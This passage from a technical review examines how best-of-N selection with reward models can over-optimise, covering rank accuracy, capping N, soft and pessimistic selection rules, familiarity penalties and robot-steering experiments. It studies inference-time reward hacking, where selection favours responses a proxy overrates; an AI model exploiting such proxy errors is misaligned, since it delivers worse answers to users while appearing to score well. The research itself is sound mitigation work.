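Eurus-RM-7B was the only model on any task whose accuracy clearly rose and then fell. It peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32 (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 10.0). With Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron-4-340B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and best-of-32 was 8 to 17 points worse than picking a program at random.

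Rank accuracy explains why some of these models do harm even at N = 2. Suppose a share p of the answers to a problem is correct, and the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one with probability a. Two random answers include one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). Selection then returns the correct one with probability a, whereas a random pick would return it half the time. The second sample therefore changes accuracy by

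V(2) − V(1) = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

This is negative whenever a is below 50 per cent. When half the answers are correct, adding a second sample lowers accuracy by 5.7 points for Starling-RM-7B, which has a rank accuracy of 38.7 per cent. In the table, the four models with a rank accuracy below 50 per cent have a best N of 1, and the two just above 50 per cent have a best N of 2. All six rank programs badly throughout the pool, not only at their highest scores.

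The method found no failures on the other four tasks. To check that it could have found them, Gui and colleagues applied it to a deliberately shallow scorer from PPE, the NaiveVerbosityModel. The scorer's tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the method can detect failures outside code. The count of six depends on how the tail is defined. With the top two answers instead of the top four, one combination on GPQA also turns negative. With the top eight, Eurus-RM-7B rises to +0.3 points.

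The wrong programs that scored highest looked more polished than the other wrong programs. They were about 13 per cent longer, slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function, and more often accompanied by an explanation outside the code. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions, which might have exposed the error. These correlations don't prove that the reward models rewarded the polish itself, but they fit the results of the asymmetric tests, in which detail and layout often outweighed correctness.

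Whether a reward model failed also depended on which language model wrote the programs. On programs by Llama 3 8B, Eurus-RM-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points and lost 1.1 points after its peak. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, its tail excess was −12.7 points and it lost 17.8 points. The other five reward models in the table also had a positive tail excess for some language models and a negative one for others. An N that is safe with one language model may therefore be unsafe with another, even for the same task and reward model.

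### The same answers with the question removed

PPE's pools cannot show what happens beyond N = 32. Gui and colleagues therefore used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They scored the answers with four reward models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Tulu 3 series.

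When the reward models received the question and answer in the usual format, none of the eight curves showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy. Seven curves peaked below N = 256, at values from 12 to 160, but accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points after the peak. A small measured loss is likely even if accuracy has only levelled off, because the peak is the highest point on a noisy curve. The intervals allow for larger losses, up to 2.8 points in one case.

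The researchers then changed the input while keeping the answers the same. The table gives the results on MATH-500 for two of the reward models.

| Input to the reward model | Tulu 3 8B: rank accuracy | Tulu 3 8B: best N | Tulu 3 8B: loss by N = 256 (points) | Skywork-V2 4B: rank accuracy | Skywork-V2 4B: best N | Skywork-V2 4B: loss by N = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 | 81.2% | 256 | none |
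| Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 | 79.9% | 256 | none |
| Placeholder for the question | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 | 79.2% | 256 | none |
| Question from another problem | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 | 63.9% | 8 | 2.3 |

Only the 6.0-point loss, for Tulu with the answer alone, is statistically supported (interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). In that condition, answers with the top 1 per cent of scores were correct less often than answers in the pool as a whole.

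The reward model may need the question to detect wrong answers, but the answer-only input also changed the format, which could also explain the result. Reward models take conversations as input in a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Without the question, the answer became the user's message, and there was no assistant reply to score.

The placeholder test separates these two changes by putting "[Question omitted]" in the user's message and leaving the answer in the assistant's reply. The reward model still lacked the question, yet the loss shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. The missing question therefore can't explain the failure by itself, and the altered template probably accounts for much of it. A developer who formats the input incorrectly could see accuracy fall as N increases, even though the reward model works well in its normal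 format.

Rank accuracy fell more with a wrong question than with a missing one. The Skywork model's rank accuracy fell by 17 points with a question from another problem, but by only 2 points with the placeholder. The small drop with the placeholder suggests that the model scores these solutions mostly on their own text, as the cipher tests on RewardBench pairs also suggested.

A preference for long answers doesn't explain Tulu's failure either, because the answers it scored highest without the question were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and less often marked a final answer. On GSM8K, Tulu's rank accuracy with the answer alone was similarly low, at 56.9 per cent, but selection accuracy fell by only 0.2 points after its peak. Low rank accuracy limits the gain from selection, but it doesn't always lead to a large fall.

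### A fall on MMLU-Pro

Accuracy did fall as N grew in an experiment in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026). The paper compares best-of-N with its own method, GGRO, which inserts a word that should raise the reward model's score when the language model is uncertain about the next word. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then among the top models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

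On MMLU-Pro questions, Lin and Zhang tested best-of-N with N = 2, 4, 8, 32 and 48. As N increased, accuracy first rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, which shows over-optimisation with a strong reward model and a modest N. GGRO's accuracy rose through eight rounds of refinement, the most they tested.

Despite the fall, best-of-64 selection was still more accurate than a single answer. In the main comparison, it answered 52.5 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, against 44.1 per cent. With a smaller language model and a weaker reward model, best-of-64 scored 44.2 per cent and a single answer 39.5 per cent.

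The result appears to conflict with the PPE measurements, in which none of 13 reward models had a negative tail excess or a supported fall in accuracy on MMLU-Pro. But accuracy can fall as N grows even when the tail excess isn't negative, because the tail excess compares the highest-scoring answers with the average answer. The highest-scoring answers can be better than average and still be worse than those with slightly lower scores.

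An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 50 per cent of the answers in the top 2 per cent of scores are correct, as are 56 per cent of those in the next 10 per cent and 42.5 per cent of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 44 per cent, and the top eighth of scores has a tail excess of more than 10 points.

| N | 1 | 8 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best-of-N | 44.0% | 50.3% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

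Accuracy peaks near N = 24 and then declines, but it stays well above that of a single answer. At N = 32, the drop from the peak would be 0.2 points, far too small to detect with 512 problems. At N = 64, it would be 1.5 points.

The PPE pools also contain answers from different language models than the other experiment used, and none of the 13 reward models is from the Skywork-V2 series. Gui and colleagues tested that series up to N = 256, but on mathematics.

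The MMLU-Pro curve is also less certain. Lin and Zhang used 210 questions in their main comparison, so the standard error is about 3.5 points at 50 per cent accuracy. The standard error of the change in accuracy between two values of N is smaller, because both are tested on the same questions. It would be about 2.2 points if a tenth of the questions switched between right and wrong. Four runs with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 0.5 points for best-of-64. That is too small to include variation between sets of questions, so the runs probably used the same set. They suggest that the result is repeatable on those questions, but not that it would hold on others.

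The results are therefore compatible. A mild fall after the first few dozen samples is plausible on MMLU-Pro with a strong reward model, and the PPE test was not designed to find it. Doing worse than random selection is a more serious failure, and among the trained reward models in PPE it occurred only on code.

### Choosing a maximum N from labelled answers

A developer with labelled answers can check for these failures before setting N. Gui and colleagues tested a simple way to do this. They split each task's problems into two halves and calculated the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they chose whichever of eight values of N between 1 and 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. Testing on separate problems matters because the N that looks best on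 one set may have scored higher partly by chance.

Across all 65 combinations, this cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over best-of-32 (interval 0.19 to 1.68). In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the average gain was 9.2 points (interval 5.2 to 13.8). These six account for nearly all of the overall gain, so the cap made almost no net difference across the other 59. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gains remained significant for four of the six: Eurus-RM-7B, Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron-4-340B.

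For the four models with a best N of 1, the gain equals the whole loss at N = 32, which means the procedure chose N = 1 for them. One sample leaves nothing to select, so the cap amounts to not using the reward model. This avoids harm, but a developer would gain more from a reward model that can rank programs. A softer selection rule, tuned on the same labels to favour high scores without always taking the highest, did almost as well, with an average gain of 9.2 points in the same six combinations and 0.7 overall.

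The cap takes effect only when the highest-scoring answers are worse than average. It would leave N = 32 unchanged for a reward model like the one in the invented MMLU-Pro example, where accuracy falls from its peak but stays above that of a single answer. The cap also cannot be relied on for N larger than the labelled pools, and changing the language model would require new labels.

### Which measurements predict good selection

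Most developers choose a reward model by its benchmark score, without using labelled pools of candidate answers from their own language model. Whether this is good enough depends on how well benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N selection.

Gui and colleagues compared three predictors of where limiting N would help. For all 65 combinations, they chose a limit on each half of the data and tested it on the other half, which gave 130 tests. The limit clearly raised accuracy in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. The table gives each predictor's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a test where a limit helped than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

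| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The difference between tail excess and rank accuracy is 0.012, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data are not enough to distinguish them. In theory, a reward model could have high rank accuracy and a bad tail, but the ones that failed here also had low rank accuracy. The spread of the scores requires no labels, but it was not useful because it contains no information about whether the high-scoring answers are correct.

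These figures come from pairs and pools on the same task. Public benchmarks use different prompts and responses, which makes prediction harder. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on the benchmark and their average results when they select responses for other tasks. Benchmark scores therefore account for about three quarters of the variation in average results (0.87² ≈ 0.76).

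The match varied by skill. The factuality section had the highest correlation, and the maths section predicted results in maths and coding well. Correlations were lower for IFEval and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores selected better answers in code and maths, in a test with one 13-billion-parameter language model.

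Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, argue that a benchmark should resemble best-of-N more closely. Their test gives the reward model one good response and a list of at least two worse ones to the same prompt. The reward model passes only if it ranks the good response above every response on the list:

list accuracy = share of lists in which r(x, y_winner) > r(x, y_loser) for all losers

A reward model fails a list if it makes one mistake, so lists are harder than pairs. Starling-RM-34B, for example, ordered 77.4 per cent of the helpfulness pairs correctly but passed only 60.4 per cent of the lists. Scores also varied more between reward models on the lists, which makes the models easier to tell apart.

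To check whether the lists predict real selection, Zhou and colleagues had scalar reward models choose the best of five responses to prompts from three other benchmarks. They then compared the models' ranking in this trial with their ranking on each type of test. Rankings by list accuracy generally matched the trial better than rankings by pair accuracy, and rankings on the original RewardBench matched it poorly. The trial gives little evidence about larger pools, since N was only 5. GPT-4 supplied the benchmark's labels, and human annotators agreed with it on about three quarters of a sample of helpfulness pairs.

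A reward model can do well on a general benchmark and still fail on a particular task. Eurus-RM-7B passed 67.9 per cent of the helpfulness lists in RMB, the highest of any scalar model. But on MBPP+, best-of-32 with the same reward model was worse than best-of-2.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of language models optimised against it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different results, and accuracy did not fully reflect over-optimisation. This finding may differ from the correlation of 0.87 partly because the two comparisons covered different ranges of reward models. A benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones but fail to rank the good ones. Most developers are choosing among good ones, and for that they need labelled answers from their own task and language model.

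### Selecting across prompts

All these measurements compare answers to the same problem. Developers who filter training data often compare scores across prompts as well, and rank accuracy does not test whether those comparisons are valid. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes a separate test, which pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the 30 per cent with the highest scores, and calculates their average human rating.

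The main experiment used four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The task was to select 454 of these 1,512 responses. A random selection would have had an average rating of 2.83, and a selection by the human ratings would have averaged 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected sets that averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

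The scores were therefore useful across prompts, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. To find out how much these constants contributed, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed them by generating 12 other responses to each prompt and subtracting their average score from the scores of the rated responses. This does not change the ranking within each prompt, so rank accuracy stays the same.

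The subtraction lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, so the loss was 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33 points. The subtraction had shifted the selection from prompts with good responses towards prompts with poor ones.

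Most of the remaining possible improvement was also in how the selected responses were divided among prompts. Choosing the right number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each model's ranking within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting those rankings as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06.

A reward model with higher rank accuracy can select worse responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on the same HelpSteer ratings, with five random seeds each. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the rating differences between its responses, while the other learned only the differences. On new prompts, the version trained only on differences had the higher rank accuracy, 76.1 against 75.3 per cent. But the responses it selected across prompts had an average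 rating 0.12 points lower, and the order was the same for every seed.

Score thresholds are even less reliable across datasets. A threshold that kept 30 per cent of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 per cent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind, it kept 46 to 60 per cent for five of the six models. A developer who fixes a minimum score on one dataset could therefore accept about twice as many responses as intended on another.

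## Selection rules that trust the top score less

A developer can keep the same scalar reward model and the full candidate pool, and change only the rule for selecting a response from the scores. These rules can select a response with a lower proxy score to reduce the chance of selecting one that the reward model overrates. Ensembles and retraining instead change the reward model, and a cap on N discards samples.

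### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws one response at random from the pool, with better odds for higher scores. The probability of drawing candidate i is

p_i = exp(β · s_i) / Σ_j exp(β · s_j)

where s_i is its proxy score. This is softmax selection, already discussed as a way to reduce instability, with β = 1/T. At β = 0 every candidate has the same chance, which is equivalent to generating a single response. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

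The table applies the rule to the four responses from the train example.

| Response | True quality | Proxy score | Chance at β = 1 | Chance at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, with clear working | 9 | 1.30 | 33% | 59% |
| B: correct, one step unexplained | 7 | 1.26 | 32% | 40% |
| C: wrong, but courteous and neat | 2 | 0.90 | 22% | 1% |
| D: correct, a bare answer | 6 | 0.40 | 13% | under 0.1% |

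Best-of-4 always returns A, which has a quality of 9. Soft selection averages 8.1 at β = 10 and 6.4 at β = 1, which is only slightly above the 6.0 average of a random pick. Soft selection does worse in this pool because the reward model ranks the best response first, so choosing any other response lowers quality.

If D is replaced with response E, which has a quality of 1 and a proxy score of 3.0, best-of-4 returns E, and so does soft selection at β = 10 in almost every draw. At β = 1, E's chance drops to 68 per cent and the average quality rises to 2.8. Compared with taking the top score, β = 1 loses 2.6 points on the original pool and gains 1.8 on the new one, so it is better on average only if about six in ten pools or more contain a response like E. The best β therefore depends on how often the reward model badly overrates a response, which can't be determined from the scores.

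Because the weights are exponential, soft selection protects least against the largest errors. If E scored 10 instead of 3, its chance of being selected at β = 1 would exceed 99.9 per cent. A suitable β also depends on the scale of the scores, so a value tuned for one reward model may favour the top score far too strongly with another.

The rule does have an advantage when N is large. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit soft best-of-N to Verdun and colleagues (2025), who proved that its output distribution converges as N grows if β stays fixed. In the limit, each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(β · score) and rescaled, and the KL divergence between the output distribution and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Suppose the language model writes E once in 500 samples and otherwise writes A, B, C and D equally often. At β = 1,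 E's share of the output levels off at 1.4 per cent, whereas best-of-1,000 returns E 86 per cent of the time. At β = 10, however, E makes up almost all of the output in the limit.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, measured the benefit of soft selection in an artificial setting. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set the true reward equal to the score for the bottom 95 per cent of responses, and made it fall as the score rose for the top 5 per cent. With the best β, which they needed the true rewards to find, soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

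### Tuning the rule on known answers

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune for choosing β or N. It takes a sample of responses for which the developer has both the proxy score and the true reward, perhaps from a more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1, then looks for the setting at which selecting harder stops raising true reward. For best-of-N this means solving

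∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where Q(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. The left side is the slope of V(N), the winner's expected true reward. In the earlier example where 1 per cent of responses are worthless but outscore all others, the solution is N = 9.5, which agrees with the peak at 9 or 10.

For soft best-of-N on percentiles, the condition on β is that true reward and percentile have zero covariance among the selected responses. β should rise if higher-scoring selections are still better on average, and fall if they are worse. Percentiles also limit the influence of extreme scores, because responses scoring 10 and 3 can be very close in rank.

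Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that V(N) has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, so the equation would have at most one solution. The theorem needs a further condition on Q. For example, suppose responses are correct only if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. Best-of-N then selects a correct response 40 per cent of the time at N = 1, 61 per cent at N = 3, 5 per cent at N = 45 and 63 per cent at N = 1,000. The equation therefore has two solutions, one at the peak and one at the trough. A developer with the calibration data can avoid the problem by calculating the whole V(N) curve.

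Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained reward models, using the gold-model design of Coste and colleagues. Where best-of-N over-optimised, soft selection with a well-chosen β reached the peak true reward and stayed there. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N also reached a peak, so much of the benefit comes from tuning rather than from the softer rule. For proxies that always disagreed with the gold model, the best setting was β = 0, which does not use the reward model.

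The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. The only setting to tune is μ. The method is meant to approximate efficiently the exponentially weighted distribution that soft best-of-N approaches, which gives the highest expected proxy score for a given KL divergence. If the scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that optimum.

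This does not make the rule safer than best-of-N. At μ = 15 it uses 16 samples on average. If 1 per cent of responses are flawed and outscore the rest, it returns a flawed one 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 per cent for best-of-16. In the experiments, its true reward rose and then collapsed just as best-of-N's did, so μ needs the same tuning as N.

### Penalising unusual responses

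Tuning β or N treats all high scores alike. If overrated responses tend to be odd ones, a rule could instead lower the scores of responses that look unusual. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, do this by comparing each response with the rest of its pool. Their rule, MBR-BoN, returns the response with the highest value of

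s_i + w · (1/N) · Σ_j U(y_i, y_j)

where U(y_i, y_j) is the similarity of two responses, calculated from numerical summaries of their text called embeddings. The weight w is the setting to tune. At w = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-N. With a very large w it ignores the reward model and returns the response most like the others, which researchers call minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

To check that the similarity term works as intended, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They measured each response's distance from the centre of its pool along the ten main directions in which the embeddings varied. The correlation between this distance and the similarity term was −0.85.

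A penalty based on how improbable a response was under the language model did no better than best-of-N in most cases. Probability is a poor guide to meaning because "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different outputs.

A typical response can still be a bad one. Suppose that many responses in a pool make C's mistake, so that the average similarity is 0.95 for C, 0.80 for A and 0.35 for E. A beats E only when w is above 3.8, but C beats A once w passes 2.7, so no value of w selects A. The rule returns E when w is small and C when it is large. The penalty helps when errors are rare and scattered, but it can hurt when the language model repeats the same error or when the best answer is unlike the others.

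Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN on general instructions from AlpacaFarm and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with up to 128 responses per prompt. They treated scores from the reward model Eurus as the true reward. The three proxy reward models were weak, with an average rank correlation with Eurus of only 0.32 to 0.40 on AlpacaFarm. MBR-BoN outperformed both best-of-N and MBR decoding in a wide range of these settings, and it also produced better preference pairs for training language models. Because the proxies were so weak, these results are little evidence of how much MBR-BoN would help with a strong reward model.

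Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compare each response with what the reward model is used to, instead of with its pool. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used prediction error to find unfamiliar situations. They train a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and large errors show where the small network has had little practice. "Curiosity" methods reward such errors to encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues subtract them:

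adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T(x, y) is the list of numbers that an intermediate layer of the reward model computes, and P(x, y) is a small network's prediction of that list. P is trained on ordinary responses from the language model, which requires prompts but no labels. λ is the setting to tune.

The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and OASST, an older open model, as the reward model. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and then also applied it to MATH-500 and hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

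| Selection by | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: N = 512 | BIG-Bench: best N | BIG-Bench: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

At N = 512, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. But choosing the most familiar response without using the score did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. On BIG-Bench, adding the reward model's score halved the accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that familiarity is a useful signal, but weaker evidence that the penalty improves selection with a useful reward model, because this reward model contributed little.

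The method needs a strong penalty. In a separate test on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of a combined score. Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2 per cent with no penalty to 72.5 with a share of 0.2, 76.0 with 0.4 and 81.0 with 0.8. The standard version of the technique, in which the fixed network has random weights, reached at most 74.9 per cent. The reward model's own internal features therefore matter, perhaps because they show when an input is unusual in ways that affect the score.

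### The dispute over best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask whether any rule can do better than best-of-N in principle. They measure the reward model's error on a prompt by the average squared difference between proxy score and true reward over the language model's own responses:

ε² = E[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]

A selection rule aims for a high expected true reward. Its regret is the amount by which its expected true reward falls short of that of a target π*, which can be any better distribution of responses. How hard the target is to reach depends on its coverage C, the average of π*(y)/π(y) over the target's responses, where π is the language model. If 2 per cent of the language model's answers are correct and the target returns only correct ones, in the same proportions as the model does, C is 50.

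No rule can guarantee a regret below about √(C · ε²). For best-of-N, with true rewards between 0 and R, the guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term is the risk that the pool contains no response as good as the target's, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is over-optimisation. Best-of-N returns any given response at most N times as often as the language model writes it, so the average squared error of selected responses is at most N · ε², and their average error is at most √N · ε.

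Huang and colleagues prove that this growth can happen. A response that the language model writes once in N samples can have an error of √N · ε without exceeding the error budget, and best-of-N has a good chance of finding it. Even with an ideal N, the worst-case regret is proportional to ε^(2/3) rather than ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 then allows a regret of 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the best possible rule.

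Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to draw responses with probability

π(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ) / τ)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and τ is the setting to tune. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, so it can't exceed (R − λ)/τ. In practice the algorithm estimates λ from N samples, then goes through the responses and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. The first accepted response is the output.

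If E makes up one response in 500 and A to D share the rest equally, then with τ = 0.5 E's share of the output rises to only 1.0 per cent, however large N becomes, and the average quality is 6.7. Best-of-16 averages 8.7, but best-of-1,000 averages only 2.1. The rule therefore produces lower quality than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, but avoids the drop in quality when N is large. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right τ its regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the theoretical limit. Calculating that τ requires C and ε, which a developer rarely knows.

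The measured gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues compared the two rules using Phi-3-Mini as the language model, with four reward models and three sets of questions. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic rule used the best τ. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, but the intervals overlapped in all but one, GSM8K with OASST. There, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9 per cent. Best-of-N still beat a single answer on average in 10 of the 12 combinations.

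Huang and colleagues' explanation is that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the theoretical limit, so there is little left to gain.

Block is also an author of the reply. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error is the wrong measure. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-N selects, and reward models learn from comparisons, not from true scores. They use the pairwise error instead:

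ε_pw = E[|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|]

Here y and y′ are two random responses from the language model, and φ is 1 if the first has the higher reward, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Without ties, ε_pw is one minus the rank accuracy on the language model's own responses. The goal also changes from expected true reward to the win rate, the probability that the selected response has a higher true reward than a fresh sample.

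Let E_M be the total probability by which the target exceeds M times the language model's own probabilities. Sriraman and Block prove that the loss in win rate for best-of-N is, up to a constant factor, at most

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

They also prove that every rule has cases where its loss is at least a constant times the minimum of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-N with the right N therefore matches the best possible rule up to a logarithmic factor. Even with the best τ, the pessimistic rule can be worse than the best alternative by an arbitrarily large factor on this measure.

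Both results can be true because the win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is. Two responses that each lose to a fresh sample count equally, even if one is slightly dull and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Huang and colleagues' hardest cases involve rare responses with large differences in true reward, and these responses barely affect the win rate. The win rate may be the natural measure for a chat product that competes on user preference, but expected reward is more informative for tasks in which one terrible answer outweighs many small improvements. A low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high expected reward.

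The two papers agree that best-of-N over-optimises when N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose keeping the highest-scoring 1/M of the pool and returning one of those responses at random instead. This rule's loss in win rate is at most a constant times (E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N), so for a fixed M, extra samples never weaken the guarantee.

In the example where 1 per cent of responses are worthless but score highest, setting M = 10 gives a top slice in which a tenth of the responses are worthless and the others have an average true reward of 0.95. The expected true reward is about 0.86 for any large N, slightly above best-of-N's peak of 0.82. The developer must still choose M, and too large an M brings the problem back. At M = 100, for example, the slice contains only worthless responses.

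Neither theory gives a useful guarantee for typical reward models at ordinary values of N. With a rank accuracy of 72 per cent, ε_pw is 0.28, and N · ε_pw exceeds 1 from N = 4. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is then uninformative. Even at 98 per cent accuracy, it is uninformative by N = 50. The squared-error bound has the same weakness. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the typical error is 0.3, √(N · ε²) exceeds 1 from N = 12. Measurements on real answers often show improvement well beyond these values of N, and they are a better guide to whether a given reward model needs hedging.

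### Adapting to the tail

Pessimistic selection passes over good responses when high scores are trustworthy. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the degree of pessimism to the distribution of the scores. The paper shows in theory that taking the top score works better when the tails are light, because an exceptional score then probably belongs to an exceptional response, and that pessimism works better when the tails are heavy.

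One tool they use is the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is. It averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k highest values to the next highest. If the four highest scores are 2.4, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, the estimate with k = 3 is 0.11. If they are 8, 4, 3 and 2, it is 0.83, which indicates a much heavier tail.

The penalty is a Tsallis divergence, whose order can be adjusted. One order gives the KL divergence, which leads to exponential weights like those of soft best-of-N. Another gives the penalty behind Huang and colleagues' straight-line weights. Best-of-Tails can therefore move between an optimistic and a pessimistic rule instead of fixing one in advance. Hsu and colleagues report that it does better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of language and reward models.

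However, a heavy tail of scores can come from a few exceptionally good answers or from large errors, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. For the same reason, Gui and colleagues could not use the spread of the highest scores to predict where to limit N.

### When one score is not enough

Many systems must meet more than one requirement, such as completing a task without causing harm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on simulated robots. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally.

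Khattar and colleagues deliberately added errors to the scorer. One version had random errors in object positions, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. Across 60 test cases, a single sample led to safe completion 43.8 per cent of the time and to a safety violation 10.3 per cent of the time. Best-of-75 with the faulty scorers improved these figures only to 47.0 and 9.1 per cent, compared with 49.8 and 4.5 per cent with an accurate simulator.

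The table compares taking the top score with soft selection at N = 75, with a β that worked comparatively well for each error.

| Error in the scorer | Top score: safe completion | Top score: violations | β | Soft: safe completion | Soft: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
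| Object positions misjudged | 44.5% | 9.8% | 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |

No single β was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of error. At β = 0.5, most of the benefit of having 75 candidates disappeared under the two errors in the arm's response. The improvements are also uncertain, because each figure comes from 600 episodes, which gives safe completion a 90 per cent interval of about ±3 points, and because the table shows values of β picked after seeing the results.

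Two of the soft results exceed the 49.8 per cent that the accurate simulator achieved with top-score selection. If that is not chance, the errors Khattar and colleagues added cannot be the whole explanation. The score covers only the next five steps, so even with an accurate simulator it is an imperfect measure of whether the robot will finish the task safely.

Reweighting the safety and task scores did not solve the problem either. Khattar and colleagues used the approach of Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, which extends HedgeTune by fitting a separate weight for each score on calibration data. In one group of tasks near simulated people, safe completion with best-of-N had fallen from 82 to 70 per cent between N = 30 and N = 75. With the fitted weights and soft selection, it rose from 80 to 86 per cent. But across all 57 cases held out from the fitting, with the same scorer error, replacing the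 original weights with the fitted ones raised safe completion only from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent. When the arm responded too weakly, the fitted weights made both safety and completion worse.

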